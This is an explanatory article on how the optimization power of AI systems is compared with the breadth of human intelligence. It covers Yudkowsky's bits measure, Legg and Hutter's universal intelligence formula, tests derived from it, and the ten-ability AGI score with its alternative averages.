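# Optimization power of current AI systems and the breadth of human intelligence: how the two are compared and how far apart they are

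## What is being compared

Optimization power is a system's ability to steer outcomes toward a goal. A chess program uses it to win games, and a builder uses it to turn timber and brick into a house. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used the idea since the 2000s to compare machines with people. A recurring claim is that AI systems may steer outcomes very well in some areas, and can even beat everyone alive at a particular task, but still have less optimization power than a human across the full range of things people do. Whether this is true depends a good deal on which tasks are counted and which people the machine has to match.

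### Strength and breadth

In *Optimization* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained optimization using a Toyota Corolla, which he said consists of very roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost every other arrangement of those atoms would not be a drivable car. Even shuffling only the air conditioner's parts would nearly always break it. The Corolla's designers therefore hit a very small target among the possible outcomes. The smaller the target, the more optimization power it takes to hit it, and a formula converts the target's size into a number of bits. The result need not be the best possible, since some of the other arrangements would be faster and safer cars.

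None of this depends on what goes on inside the system. LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essays, has a reference entry on optimization, which he last edited in May 2026 and which the mirror site GreaterWrong carries as *Optimization*. The entry explains optimization in terms of prediction. Anyone who plays the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, or the chess engine Stockfish, can be confident of losing without being able to predict the opponent's next move, because the opponent's goal is a better guide to the result than any guess about the moves. Ascribing a goal to a ball rolling down a rough mountainside doesn't help predict where it will stop. That requires following the slope from point to point, since the ball may well get stuck in a hollow halfway down. So it makes sense to call Stockfish an optimizer, whether or not it understands chess, and much less sense to call the ball one.

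A system can be strong in one area and have almost no ability in others. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, as Steve Newman recounts in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (2025). According to an older version of the LessWrong reference entry, Deep Blue had high optimization power in chess but almost none in any other field. Unlike Kasparov, it could not have planned a bus journey.

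Breadth is the range of kinds of task on which a system performs well. General intelligence is the ability to do well, or learn to do well, across a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter identified the features shared by experts' informal definitions of intelligence and expressed them mathematically. In words, their definition was "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) called this the "optimization power" concept of intelligence, so the term as used there includes breadth. Someone using it this way can say that AI has less optimization power than a person while conceding that it plays better chess.

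Yudkowsky distinguished power from intelligence. A reader of the 2008 essay objected that if intelligence meant the ability to shape the world, a man would become less intelligent when he lost his limbs. Yudkowsky answered that the man would become less powerful, and that intelligence means using time, computing resources, senses and limbs efficiently. Most AI models have no limbs. A model that can plan a dinner but cannot lift a pan has little power to make the dinner, which does not settle how intelligent it is.

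### The contrast of 2008

The comparison with the human range goes back to an essay Yudkowsky published in June 2008, whose book version, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, is on the site Read the Sequences. Yudkowsky argues there that a bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither could work out how to do the other's job, and whatever a cat learns dies with it. Evolution produced all three animals, but slowly. Human brains were the first to make things both quickly and in a variety like evolution's, and language and writing let people add to what earlier people had made. In the discussion under his September essay, Yudkowsky grouped "modern-day narrow-domain Artificial Intelligences" with nonprimate organisms.

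In 2008 that was hard to dispute, because engineers built each program for one job. A single 2026 model drafts legal documents, fills in spreadsheets and repairs software. It is plainly not specialized the way a beaver is, so the old argument cannot show how it compares with a person.

### Why the comparison matters for forecasts

What an AI system can do depends on both its strength and its breadth. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2008 essay that an AI with only a weak ability to steer the future could neither help nor harm humanity much, while one with a strong ability could do either, even if philosophers declined to call it intelligent.

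The argument about breadth is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across the range of mental tasks. Benjamin Todd, who writes on the future of AI, argued early in 2026 in *Do we already have AGI?* that an AI with narrower abilities than people remains a tool and makes its users more productive, as earlier technologies did. An AI that could do almost everything a person does could work independently, and would be more like extra workers than extra equipment. Todd thinks this could bring explosive economic growth, or leave people without control over events. Electricity and the internet, by comparison, kept growth at about 2% a year.

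Breadth may matter less if a system is strong in the right field. Todd allows that an AI that excelled at scientific research but could not do most other jobs might still transform society. An AI that could do AI research might also produce the missing breadth. Todd put the chance of fully automated AI research before 2029 at about 25%, with general AI possibly following soon after. Yudkowsky's June 2008 essay contains an early form of the idea. It argues that an AI too weak to improve its own design gains nothing by trying, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain, but one above that threshold could keep improving. A forecaster who establishes that AI is narrower than a person therefore still has to ask where the gaps are, because a gap in cooking has very different consequences from a gap in programming.

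### Models, agents and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. In mid-November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026). Google offered Carbon to cyber defenders first, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Google had opened another Gemini 4 model, Argon, to the public in October. Anthropic also has Claude Mythos 5.2, which is available only to selected organisations, as Goel notes in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* (2026).

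A model by itself answers a prompt. An agent is a model that acts in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a program or opening a web page, then uses the result to choose the next action, until it finishes or stops. Agents can work in teams. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes an Anthropic demonstration in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system, with drivers, storage, windows, a login screen and an installer. It is not obvious whether such a team should be compared with one programmer or with a software company.

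Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring them. Benchmarks have two weaknesses that tend to make AI systems look more capable than they are. First, a model's developer may have access to the test beforehand. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) reports that o3, an OpenAI model, answered over a quarter of the questions in a very hard set of mathematics problems. OpenAI had helped pay for the set and had access to it while developing the model. Second, benchmark tasks tend to be separate problems with known answers, while people at work often have to find out what the problem is, whether anyone can solve it, and when to give up.

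A model's result also depends on the harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do during a test. Journal du Net's *Gemini 4* (2026) describes a web design comparison in which three frontier models had the same minimal harness. It let each model write a page and then take screenshots to check it. Without the screenshots, the models could not have seen how their pages looked. Harnesses often differ between the models in a comparison. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* (2026) relays that caution about a test of unfamiliar problems, where a feature such as persistent memory can change the result.

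A low score may reflect a poor harness, which is the software around the model. Some people conclude that models already have the raw ability for AGI and need only better software. Todd disagrees, because some of the gaps look to him like gaps in skill, and because a system that needs software nobody has built does not yet exist. This seems right about what AI can do today. Whether a gap comes from the harness or the model still matters for forecasts, because a new harness may take much less time to build than a new model.

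### Which humans

A human baseline is the human performance that an AI's score is compared with. It depends on the test conditions as much as the AI's score does. A commenter on Todd's essay pointed out that an expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and better still with mathematical software. A baseline is of little use unless readers know who the people were, how long they had and what tools they could use.

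People also confuse four standards of human performance. For most mental work, the least demanding is the average adult. Todd notes that models can win gold at the mathematics Olympiad, which most people could not, but finds this comparison uninteresting because employers do not hire people at random. The average adult is harder to match at tasks such as clearing a table or finding the way through a crowded station, which most adults do about as well as anyone needs to.

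In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than twenty others proposed a ten-ability score that uses a well-educated adult as its reference person. Such an adult has broad schooling and no special training in most of what a tester might ask.

Matching a skilled professional in each field is a much harder standard. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, as Todd describes it, grades systems by whether they beat the median skilled person, the 90th percentile, or everybody. OpenAI's charter uses an economic version of the standard, quoted by Brookings in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence*: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Bulgarian newspaper Standart reports in *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in September 2026 that the era of AGI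 might be beginning.

No single person meets the professional standard in every occupation. A good tax lawyer is not also a good nurse and a good structural engineer, so an AI could fail this test in half of all occupations and still do more kinds of skilled work than any individual. But a list of the lawyer's present skills leaves out that she could have trained as a nurse instead. General intelligence includes the ability to learn new skills, and a model that already knows many trades may still be worse than she is at learning a new one.

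Comparing an AI with humanity as a whole is different from comparing it with one person. In a comment on Yudkowsky's September 2008 essay, a reader named Will said he might manage to build a motor vehicle if he had a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but perhaps only a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky agreed that a nuclear power plant takes more than one person or one crew, writing that "it takes an economy and a history of science". The same is true of the Corolla, so comparing an AI model with the car's designers means comparing it with a company, its suppliers and a century of engineering. The claim about a human brain concerns one person, though one who has been to school and can look things up. Models also draw on humanity's accumulated knowledge, since they learn from what people have written.

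The set of tasks that count toward AGI has also changed. According to Science News, AGI at first meant a machine that could do anything a person could, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics fell behind the rest of computing, most researchers narrowed the term to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to only the economically valuable ones. Each change made the definition easier to meet.

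### The uneven profile

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Many psychologists attribute this to a general factor, *g*. Others, including the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan, argue that intelligence tests reflect the culture and conditions of their time, as Scientific American reports in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* The correlation itself is well established, and employers rely on it, since someone who has passed the bar exam can almost certainly also book a train ticket.

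An AI system's skill at one task is not a safe guide to its skill at others, because AI abilities are uneven, or "jagged" as they are often called. Systems are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, sometimes when the tasks look closely related. Science News reported early in 2025 that models which could answer doctoral-level science questions failed to count the letter r in "strawberry". That example is old, and the gaps change quickly. Early in 2026 Todd listed several things at which AI was still worse than almost all people, including managing any project longer than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and running a vending machine while someone tries to cheat it. Models also could not keep learning from experience for longer than about a week. By November Fable 5.2 had kept a thousand agents working on an operating system for eight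 days, though this was a software project and did not involve managing a contractor.

The frontier models also have different strengths. Tom's Hardware reported that Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis's overall ranking at launch but trailed Claude Opus 5.5 at programming and several lower-ranked models at knowledge work.

AI abilities look uneven partly because they are measured against human abilities. Newman's essay reverses the comparison. Human abilities look very odd by a calculator's standards, because even a simple computer is good at arithmetic, while people are bad at it because simple operations under rigid rules make poor use of a flexible brain.

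How far an uneven system falls below a person also depends on how its results are combined. In an average over many tasks, great strength in mathematics can make up for weakness in housework. Counting the tasks on which the system reaches human level gives no extra credit for exceeding it. For many jobs the system's weakest skill matters most, because an AI that does nine-tenths of the work superbly still needs a person for the rest.

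## Measuring optimization power in bits

In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization power in bits. His September essay *Optimization* sketches the calculation, and a longer essay in October, *Measuring Optimization Power*, discusses the complications.

The calculation starts from a list of all the outcomes that could have happened, ranked from the one the system most prefers to the one it least prefers. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system achieved, and divide by the total number. The fraction is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. Its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed, is the optimization power in bits:

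bits = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ all possible outcomes)

Suppose a courier wants the fastest route through ten junctions and can turn left or right at each. A driver who tossed a coin at every junction would be equally likely to take any of the 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible routes. If the courier finds the fastest, she scores 10 bits, one for each turn she had to get right, because only one route in 1,024 is that good. The second-fastest route scores 9 bits. The third-fastest scores about 8.4 bits, because three routes in 1,024 are at least as good. A route in the middle of the ranking scores 1 bit, and the slowest scores 0.

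Each extra bit halves the target, so 20 bits is enough to hit a target of one in a million. The score depends only on rank. If the fastest of 1,024 routes takes 20 minutes and the slowest takes 21, finding the fastest still scores 10 bits, although it saves at most a minute.

### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky proposed measuring intelligence by dividing a system's optimization power by the resources it used. In *Optimization* he recalls a senior AI researcher who suggested rating AI systems by their memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought this counted resources as achievements. By his own standard evolution is stupid, even though it produced butterflies and engineers had not, because it needed a planet full of species and an enormous amount of time.

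A courier who drives and times all 1,024 routes will find the fastest and score 10 bits. A courier who looks at a map and drives only one route, the third-fastest, scores 8.4 bits. The first has more optimization power, but most people would call the second more intelligent. Dividing each courier's bits by the number of routes driven also ranks the second higher.

Dividing bits by resources, however, favors a search that stops early. A driver who picks a single route by tossing coins will average about 1.4 bits, compared with 0.01 bits per route for the driver who tried them all, because doubling the number of random tries adds only about one bit. It is safer to compare the resources that systems use to achieve similar results. The ratio also depends on which resource is counted, since a brain that runs on little energy does well per unit of energy but may do worse per unit of time.

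Legg and Hutter argued that putting resource limits into a definition of intelligence is either superfluous, because every real system has such limits anyway, or wrong. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person because its brain was smaller. They considered efficiency important but separate from intelligence. A data centre that did everything as well as one person but used far more electricity would be as intelligent as the person on Legg and Hutter's view, and less intelligent on Yudkowsky's.

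### Why bits do not settle breadth

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky's full definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization", so a large number of bits in one domain is not enough to show intelligence. But the formula covers only one ranking of one set of outcomes and gives no way to combine results from different domains.

In a hypothetical comparison across 20 areas, a specialist system can reach about the best trillionth of outcomes (40 bits) in two areas but does nothing useful in the other 18. A generalist system reaches the best eighth of outcomes (3 bits) in all 20.

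| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Total bits | 80 | 60 |
| Average per area | 4 | 3 |
| Lowest area | 0 | 3 |
| Areas with at least 3 bits | 2 | 20 |

The specialist has the higher total and the generalist has the higher minimum, and both rankings are reasonable. If the areas are independent, the total measures how unlikely it is to match all the results by chance, which is harder for the specialist's results, but it doesn't measure breadth. The minimum does reflect breadth, but one missing skill reduces it to zero, however strong the others are, and most people have no ability at all in some areas.

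The total also depends on where one area ends and the next begins. Dividing one of the specialist's areas, say board games, into ten separate games with 40 bits in each raises its total from 80 to 440 without any change in what it can do. Testers face the same choices when they average scores for different mental abilities. Bits give the scores a common unit, but someone still has to decide what counts as an area and how much each one matters.

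### Objections to the measure

The most basic difficulty is how to count the outcomes. A working Toyota Corolla scores about a dozen bits if it is compared with a few thousand ways of arranging its air conditioner's parts, but an astronomical number if it is compared with every arrangement of its atoms. Yudkowsky's answer was to weight each outcome by how probable it would have been without an optimizer. The score then measures how surprised someone would be by the result if they believed nothing was steering it.

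The measure also accounts for some easy environments. A gardener whose tomato harvest is the third best of 1,024 equally likely harvests scores 8.4 bits. If the valley is so sunny that one untended garden in four does as well, she scores only 2 bits. However, this calculation requires knowing how untended gardens do, and no such figures exist for most of what people and AI systems achieve.

People also tend to measure optimization from the baseline of their own abilities. *Measuring Optimization Power* explains that a solution a person finds obvious seems to need no optimization, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. Yudkowsky thought this was one reason people said that AI had made no progress. It can also be unclear whether to credit the bits to the programmers or the machine. For Deep Blue's programmers, writing the program was a single achievement that covered all its later games,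 but if we count game by game, the machine gets credit for new bits each time.

The formula also depends on the system's preferences. Any particular sequence of 30 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, so if a mind wanted exactly the sequence that occurred, it exerted 30 bits. An observer free to invent preferences could therefore find a powerful optimizer behind anything. Yudkowsky replied that the observer should use part of the evidence to infer what the system wants and how powerful it is, then check whether this predicts the rest better than a simpler explanation would. Attributing preferences to a coin that always lands heads adds nothing, because "it always lands heads" already explains the facts. The method works for a chess engine that wins game after game. It works less well for a system with circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, because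 they provide no ranking of outcomes to count from. One commenter on *Optimization* thought people often have preferences like that.

Luck can inflate a single result. One in 1,024 couriers who choose their route by tossing coins will take the fastest one and score the full 10 bits. Repeated trials show whether she can do it again. If the observer knows how likely each result is and how much the courier values it, the observer can instead calculate the expected value of her plan and measure what fraction of possible plans are at least as good. But an observer who knows less than the system may mistake an excellent plan for a poor one, and will then underestimate the system until its results repeatedly turn out better than expected.

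Two targets can be equally small but differ in how hard they are to hit. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared a system that climbs the only hill in a landscape with one that finds the highest of many peaks. The second seems more capable, even if both targets are the same size. Similarly, a random guess can be as unlikely to find the one number that makes a sum come out right as to find the one setting of many switches that satisfies a complicated logical formula. A pocket calculator can solve the first problem immediately, while the second can be too hard for a large computer. Yudkowsky accepted that bits do not capture this difference. He said he was measuring the size of the target, and that difficulty depends on who is searching, since chess might be trivial to a sufficiently advanced mind. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it means that equal scores on two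 tasks are not evidence of equal ability.

The last dispute is about whether the score already accounts for resources. One commenter on *Optimization* objected that if time and computing aren't counted, exhaustive search, which tries every option, usually scores highest. Defenders of the measure answer that it scores the outcome actually achieved, so a machine still searching when its deadline passes scores close to zero. This seems right for a particular machine with particular hardware and a deadline. It doesn't give a single score to an algorithm considered by itself, because exhaustive search scores higher after ten years than after ten minutes. A language model is closer to the algorithm, since its results can improve when it has longer to work.

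Yudkowsky did not expect exact scores. Outside small formal problems, he wrote, nobody can calculate them, and the measure is an ideal to approximate.

### Later attempts

Attempts to make the measure precise have mostly focused on how to describe the world without the optimizer. The obvious generalization replaces the count of outcomes with a probability distribution over future states of the world, then adds up the probability of every state at least as good as the one that happened. This requires describing what would have happened if the optimizer had done nothing. For an AI in a sealed computer, doing nothing could mean having its output switched off, but it is hard to say what it would mean for natural selection or a forest fire.

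Another possible baseline replaces the system's output with random signals. This is well defined for an AI that acts only through a network cable. It also works sensibly for people with physical disabilities, because it compares the signals a brain sends with the other signals it could have sent, whatever the body then does with them. But random signals can do more harm than no signals. A car steered at random crashes, while a car with no driver stays parked, so a terrible driver can look good against the random baseline.

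Another version uses the value of each option instead of its rank. It takes the expected value of the action the system chose, subtracts the average expected value of all the available actions, and divides by the standard deviation of those expected values. Rescaling the values or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score. Unlike the original measure, this one distinguishes a slightly better choice from a much better one, but it requires an observer to know how much the system values each outcome, not just how it ranks them.

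People were still working on how to measure optimization power in 2023 and 2024, in posts such as "Towards Measures of Optimisation" and "Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame", which link to *Measuring Optimization Power*. No version of the measure has become standard.

### A formula that includes breadth

Legg and Hutter instead built breadth into their definition of intelligence. In their setting, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice and change the guess. Legg and Hutter argued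 that almost any task can be described as this kind of exchange between an agent and an environment.

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
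- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string will do.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.
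- Σ means adding up the results, and Υ (upsilon) is the final score.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments with the largest weights.

The limit on rewards makes this a measure of breadth. No environment gives a total reward above 1, so a specialist cannot make up for failure elsewhere by being extraordinarily good at one thing. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is a single, fairly complex environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter concluded that a very basic learner that only keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after which observations would score higher than Deep Blue.

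Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain specializes in processing information from human senses. They allowed that some learning algorithms might do about as well as people. At the top of the scale is AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody can build. It always picks the action with the highest expected reward across all the environments it might be in.

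Nobody can compute the score either. Proving that a program is the shortest one for its job requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and there is no general method for telling which will eventually stop. A search can therefore put an upper limit on the complexity but can't, in general, establish its exact value. The sum also covers infinitely many environments, each of which may go on forever.

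### Objections to the formula

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter call the computer that runs the programs the reference machine, and they expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly intelligent agents. But eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the score is "entirely subjective", because it depends on which universal machine someone chooses.

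The weighting also gives almost no weight to most of what people care about. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on the rest. A program that simulated a kitchen or an office would be far longer than 100 bits on any simple machine. Its weight would be less than one part in 10³⁰, so an agent could fail at cooking and office work with almost no effect on its score.

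Other critics do not accept Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes this position, though it supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments. An alternative from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel lets the evaluator choose which goals and environments are likely. A second version also divides by the computing resources used, as Yudkowsky's measure does. Letting the evaluator choose can restore weight to the kitchen, but it makes the score openly dependent on that choice.

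### Tests based on the formula

The best-known approximation is the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, which is an agent's average reward across randomly generated environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) generated random programs in a programming language with eight symbols and used each one as an environment. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so simple environments come up more often and their complexity doesn't have to be calculated. Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran too long. They ran each of the others twice, reversing the sign of the rewards the second time, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

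Legg and Veness tested simple learning programs, mostly on 10,000 sampled environments each. With 100,000 steps per environment, the programs ranked in the order they expected, from random choice up to a workable approximation of AIXI. Small changes to the reference machine made little difference, though Legg and Veness tried only one basic design.

A person could not take this test. At four seconds per action, 100,000 steps in one environment would take about 111 hours, and 10,000 environments would take more than a century without sleep. It is also unclear whether people would do well. Legg and Veness looked at some of the environments and found that many of those produced by 30-symbol programs seemed incomprehensible.

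In *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, Insa Cabrera (2011) gave people a much shorter test of a related kind. The 20 participants were doctoral students, researchers and professors from a university department. They moved between cells on a screen, where one computer-controlled character left rewards and another left penalties, both following a repeating pattern. Each person did seven exercises, with 350 actions in total. On a scale from −1 to 1, where random moves should average 0, the people averaged 0.237. Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns a value for each action in each situation, averaged 0.259 on the same exercises, but the difference was not statistically significant.

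The comparison was not quite fair to the people. Most needed half the test to understand how it worked, while Insa Cabrera had chosen the algorithm's settings by trying 400 combinations on similar exercises. But he did not think a fairer version would necessarily put people ahead. He suspected that the choice of environments was the problem, because randomly generated simple worlds leave almost no room for cooperation or for building on earlier knowledge. He concluded that the test did not put people and algorithms on a common scale.

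That conclusion relies partly on the belief that people are obviously more intelligent than Q-learning. A defender of the formula could accept the result instead, since Legg and Hutter had already said that people might not score very highly. Perhaps people have no great advantage in small abstract worlds unlike the one they live in. In that case, a high score would not show that an AI can do the range of things that people do.

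The closest thing to a score for frontier models comes from a different branch of the same tradition. In the 1990s José Hernández-Orallo helped to devise the C-test, in which test-takers supply the next item in a sequence and the difficulty of each question is calculated from the complexity of its pattern. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) rebuilt the test for language models. One sequence begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, the first letters of the chemical elements' symbols. A question's difficulty depends on the smallest hint that lets a small reference model continue the sequence correctly, and on how long that model takes. The result is in bits, but it measures the difficulty of a question, whereas Yudkowsky's bits measure the rarity of an outcome.

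Twelve language models took the test. With the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B as the reference, GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate fell to two-thirds at about 129 bits and to one-third at 190. For Claude Fable 5.1 the figures were 116 and 165. The models' abilities agreed fairly well with a general index of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI. But the problem of choosing a reference machine remained. With another small model, Phi-4, as the reference and a somewhat different set of questions, Fable's success rate fell to two-thirds at 130 bits and Sol's at 125, reversing their order.

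The test also covers only sequences. Legg and Veness had criticized the original C-test for this, because continuing a sequence doesn't require exploring an environment to find out how it works. No people took the new version, so there is no human baseline to compare the models' scores with.

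## A score built from ten mental abilities

Psychologists have tested people's mental abilities for more than a century, so a comparison based on their tests can draw on many human results. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to express the breadth of human ability as a percentage. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Bengio is one of his 32 co-authors. An AI scores 100% if it meets the paper's definition of AGI, which is that it can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the variety of mental tasks it can do and how well it does them.

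### The ten abilities

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. The theory relies on factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at mentally rotating shapes are usually good at solving mazes too, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests now follow it.

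Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10 points. The score leaves out physical skills such as lifting a pan, so a model loses no points for lacking them.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than a loaf of bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
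| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic up to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding an item to it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a short story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after it has turned | 0 | 4 |
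| Auditory processing | Write down a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text or react to a signal quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Most of the points depend on pass marks. A model earns both points for science if it gets the top grade in two of three Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at the end of high school. It earns four points for not inventing facts only if it invents them on fewer than 5% of the questions in a test called SimpleQA. There is no official set of questions, and anyone can grade a model by hand, so two graders may reach different totals.

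GPT-5's biggest gains over GPT-4 were in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It was still three points short of full marks in reasoning, losing two on finding the rule behind a visual pattern and one on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. In hearing, it could transcribe speech but scored no points for rhythm or musical judgment.

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. The tests first give the AI something new to learn, such as the names and hobbies of several fictional people, a 3,000-word story or a named cipher. The questions come in a new session, often after the equivalent of two days of other experience, so the AI can't look back through the conversation for the answers. Both models failed at linking new facts, remembering the gist of a story and recalling things exactly. Their training had ended before anyone used them, and nothing they processed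 afterward changed them.

Developers can partly make up for this with very long prompts, or with a tool that searches saved documents. But a long prompt takes a lot of computation to process and cannot hold weeks of experience. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make models look more general than they are. They concluded that the AI systems of 2025 were narrower overall than well-educated people, though far smarter at some tasks.

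### How much one zero should count

A plain average lets GPT-5's perfect mathematics make up for its missing memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to this, because general intelligence in people involves being at least adequate at everything essential. The alternative is an average that penalizes weak spots. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as percentages, a whole family of averages has the form

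M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. At 0 the formula is defined separately as the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. As p goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest of the ten scores.

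A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. The effect on GPT-5's published profile is drastic:

| Treatment of memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published (0%) | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| Raised to 30% | 60% | 54% | 49% |
| Left out | 63% | 58% | 53% |

Nearly all the difference between the averages comes from memory storage. Scores on the other nine abilities are also uneven, but not enough for the choice of average to matter much.

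Fourati averages the results over every value of p between −1 and 1 instead of choosing one. The resulting coherence score is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. (The calculation starts from an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, one percentage point above the published total.) If GPT-5 had scored 30% for memory storage, its coherence score would be between 49% and 60%, so its low score is largely due to the lack of that one ability.

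It also depends on which tiny positive number Fourati uses in place of zeros to stop the formula from breaking down. Fourati's choice gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, where the true figure is zero. A number a thousand times larger would have roughly doubled that 16%, and nothing about GPT-5 determines which number is right.

Fourati argues that the stricter score is more accurate because it is closer to results on hard reasoning tests. It gives GPT-5 24% instead of 57%, and versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. It gives GPT-4 7%, close to the 6% GPT-4 scored on a different test. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two models, each compared on a different test. There is also no particular reason to expect the percentage of puzzles a model solves to equal a percentage of human ability.

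A harsh average also works only if a zero means "no ability", but many of these zeros mean only that a model missed a pass mark. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning, although it answered 70.8% of questions correctly on part of SPACE, one of the tests in that category. The pass mark was 80%, and people scored 88.9%. Fourati also applies the geometric mean inside each ability, which cuts GPT-5's hearing score from 60% to almost nothing because it failed at rhythm, music and speech sounds. That goes too far, since a person who can't keep a beat can still follow a lecture. The zero for memory storage is much closer to a real lack of ability, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

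### Which gaps are hardest to close

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja (one of Hendrycks's co-authors) and Hiscott (2025) examined what it would take to earn each of the missing points. The essay sorts advances into ordinary engineering, breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and rare changes that reshape the whole field, such as the pretrained Transformers behind today's language models.

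Most of the gaps are ordinary engineering problems. OpenAI's models improved from 43.8% to 70.8% on the SPACE questions in about 15 months. Speech was improving quickly at companies that prioritized it, and Anthropic's models invented facts far less often than GPT-5, which did so on more than 30% of SimpleQA questions. Even the weakness in visual reasoning may be mostly a problem with perceiving images. When testers described the puzzles from a visual IQ test in words instead of showing the pictures, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people.

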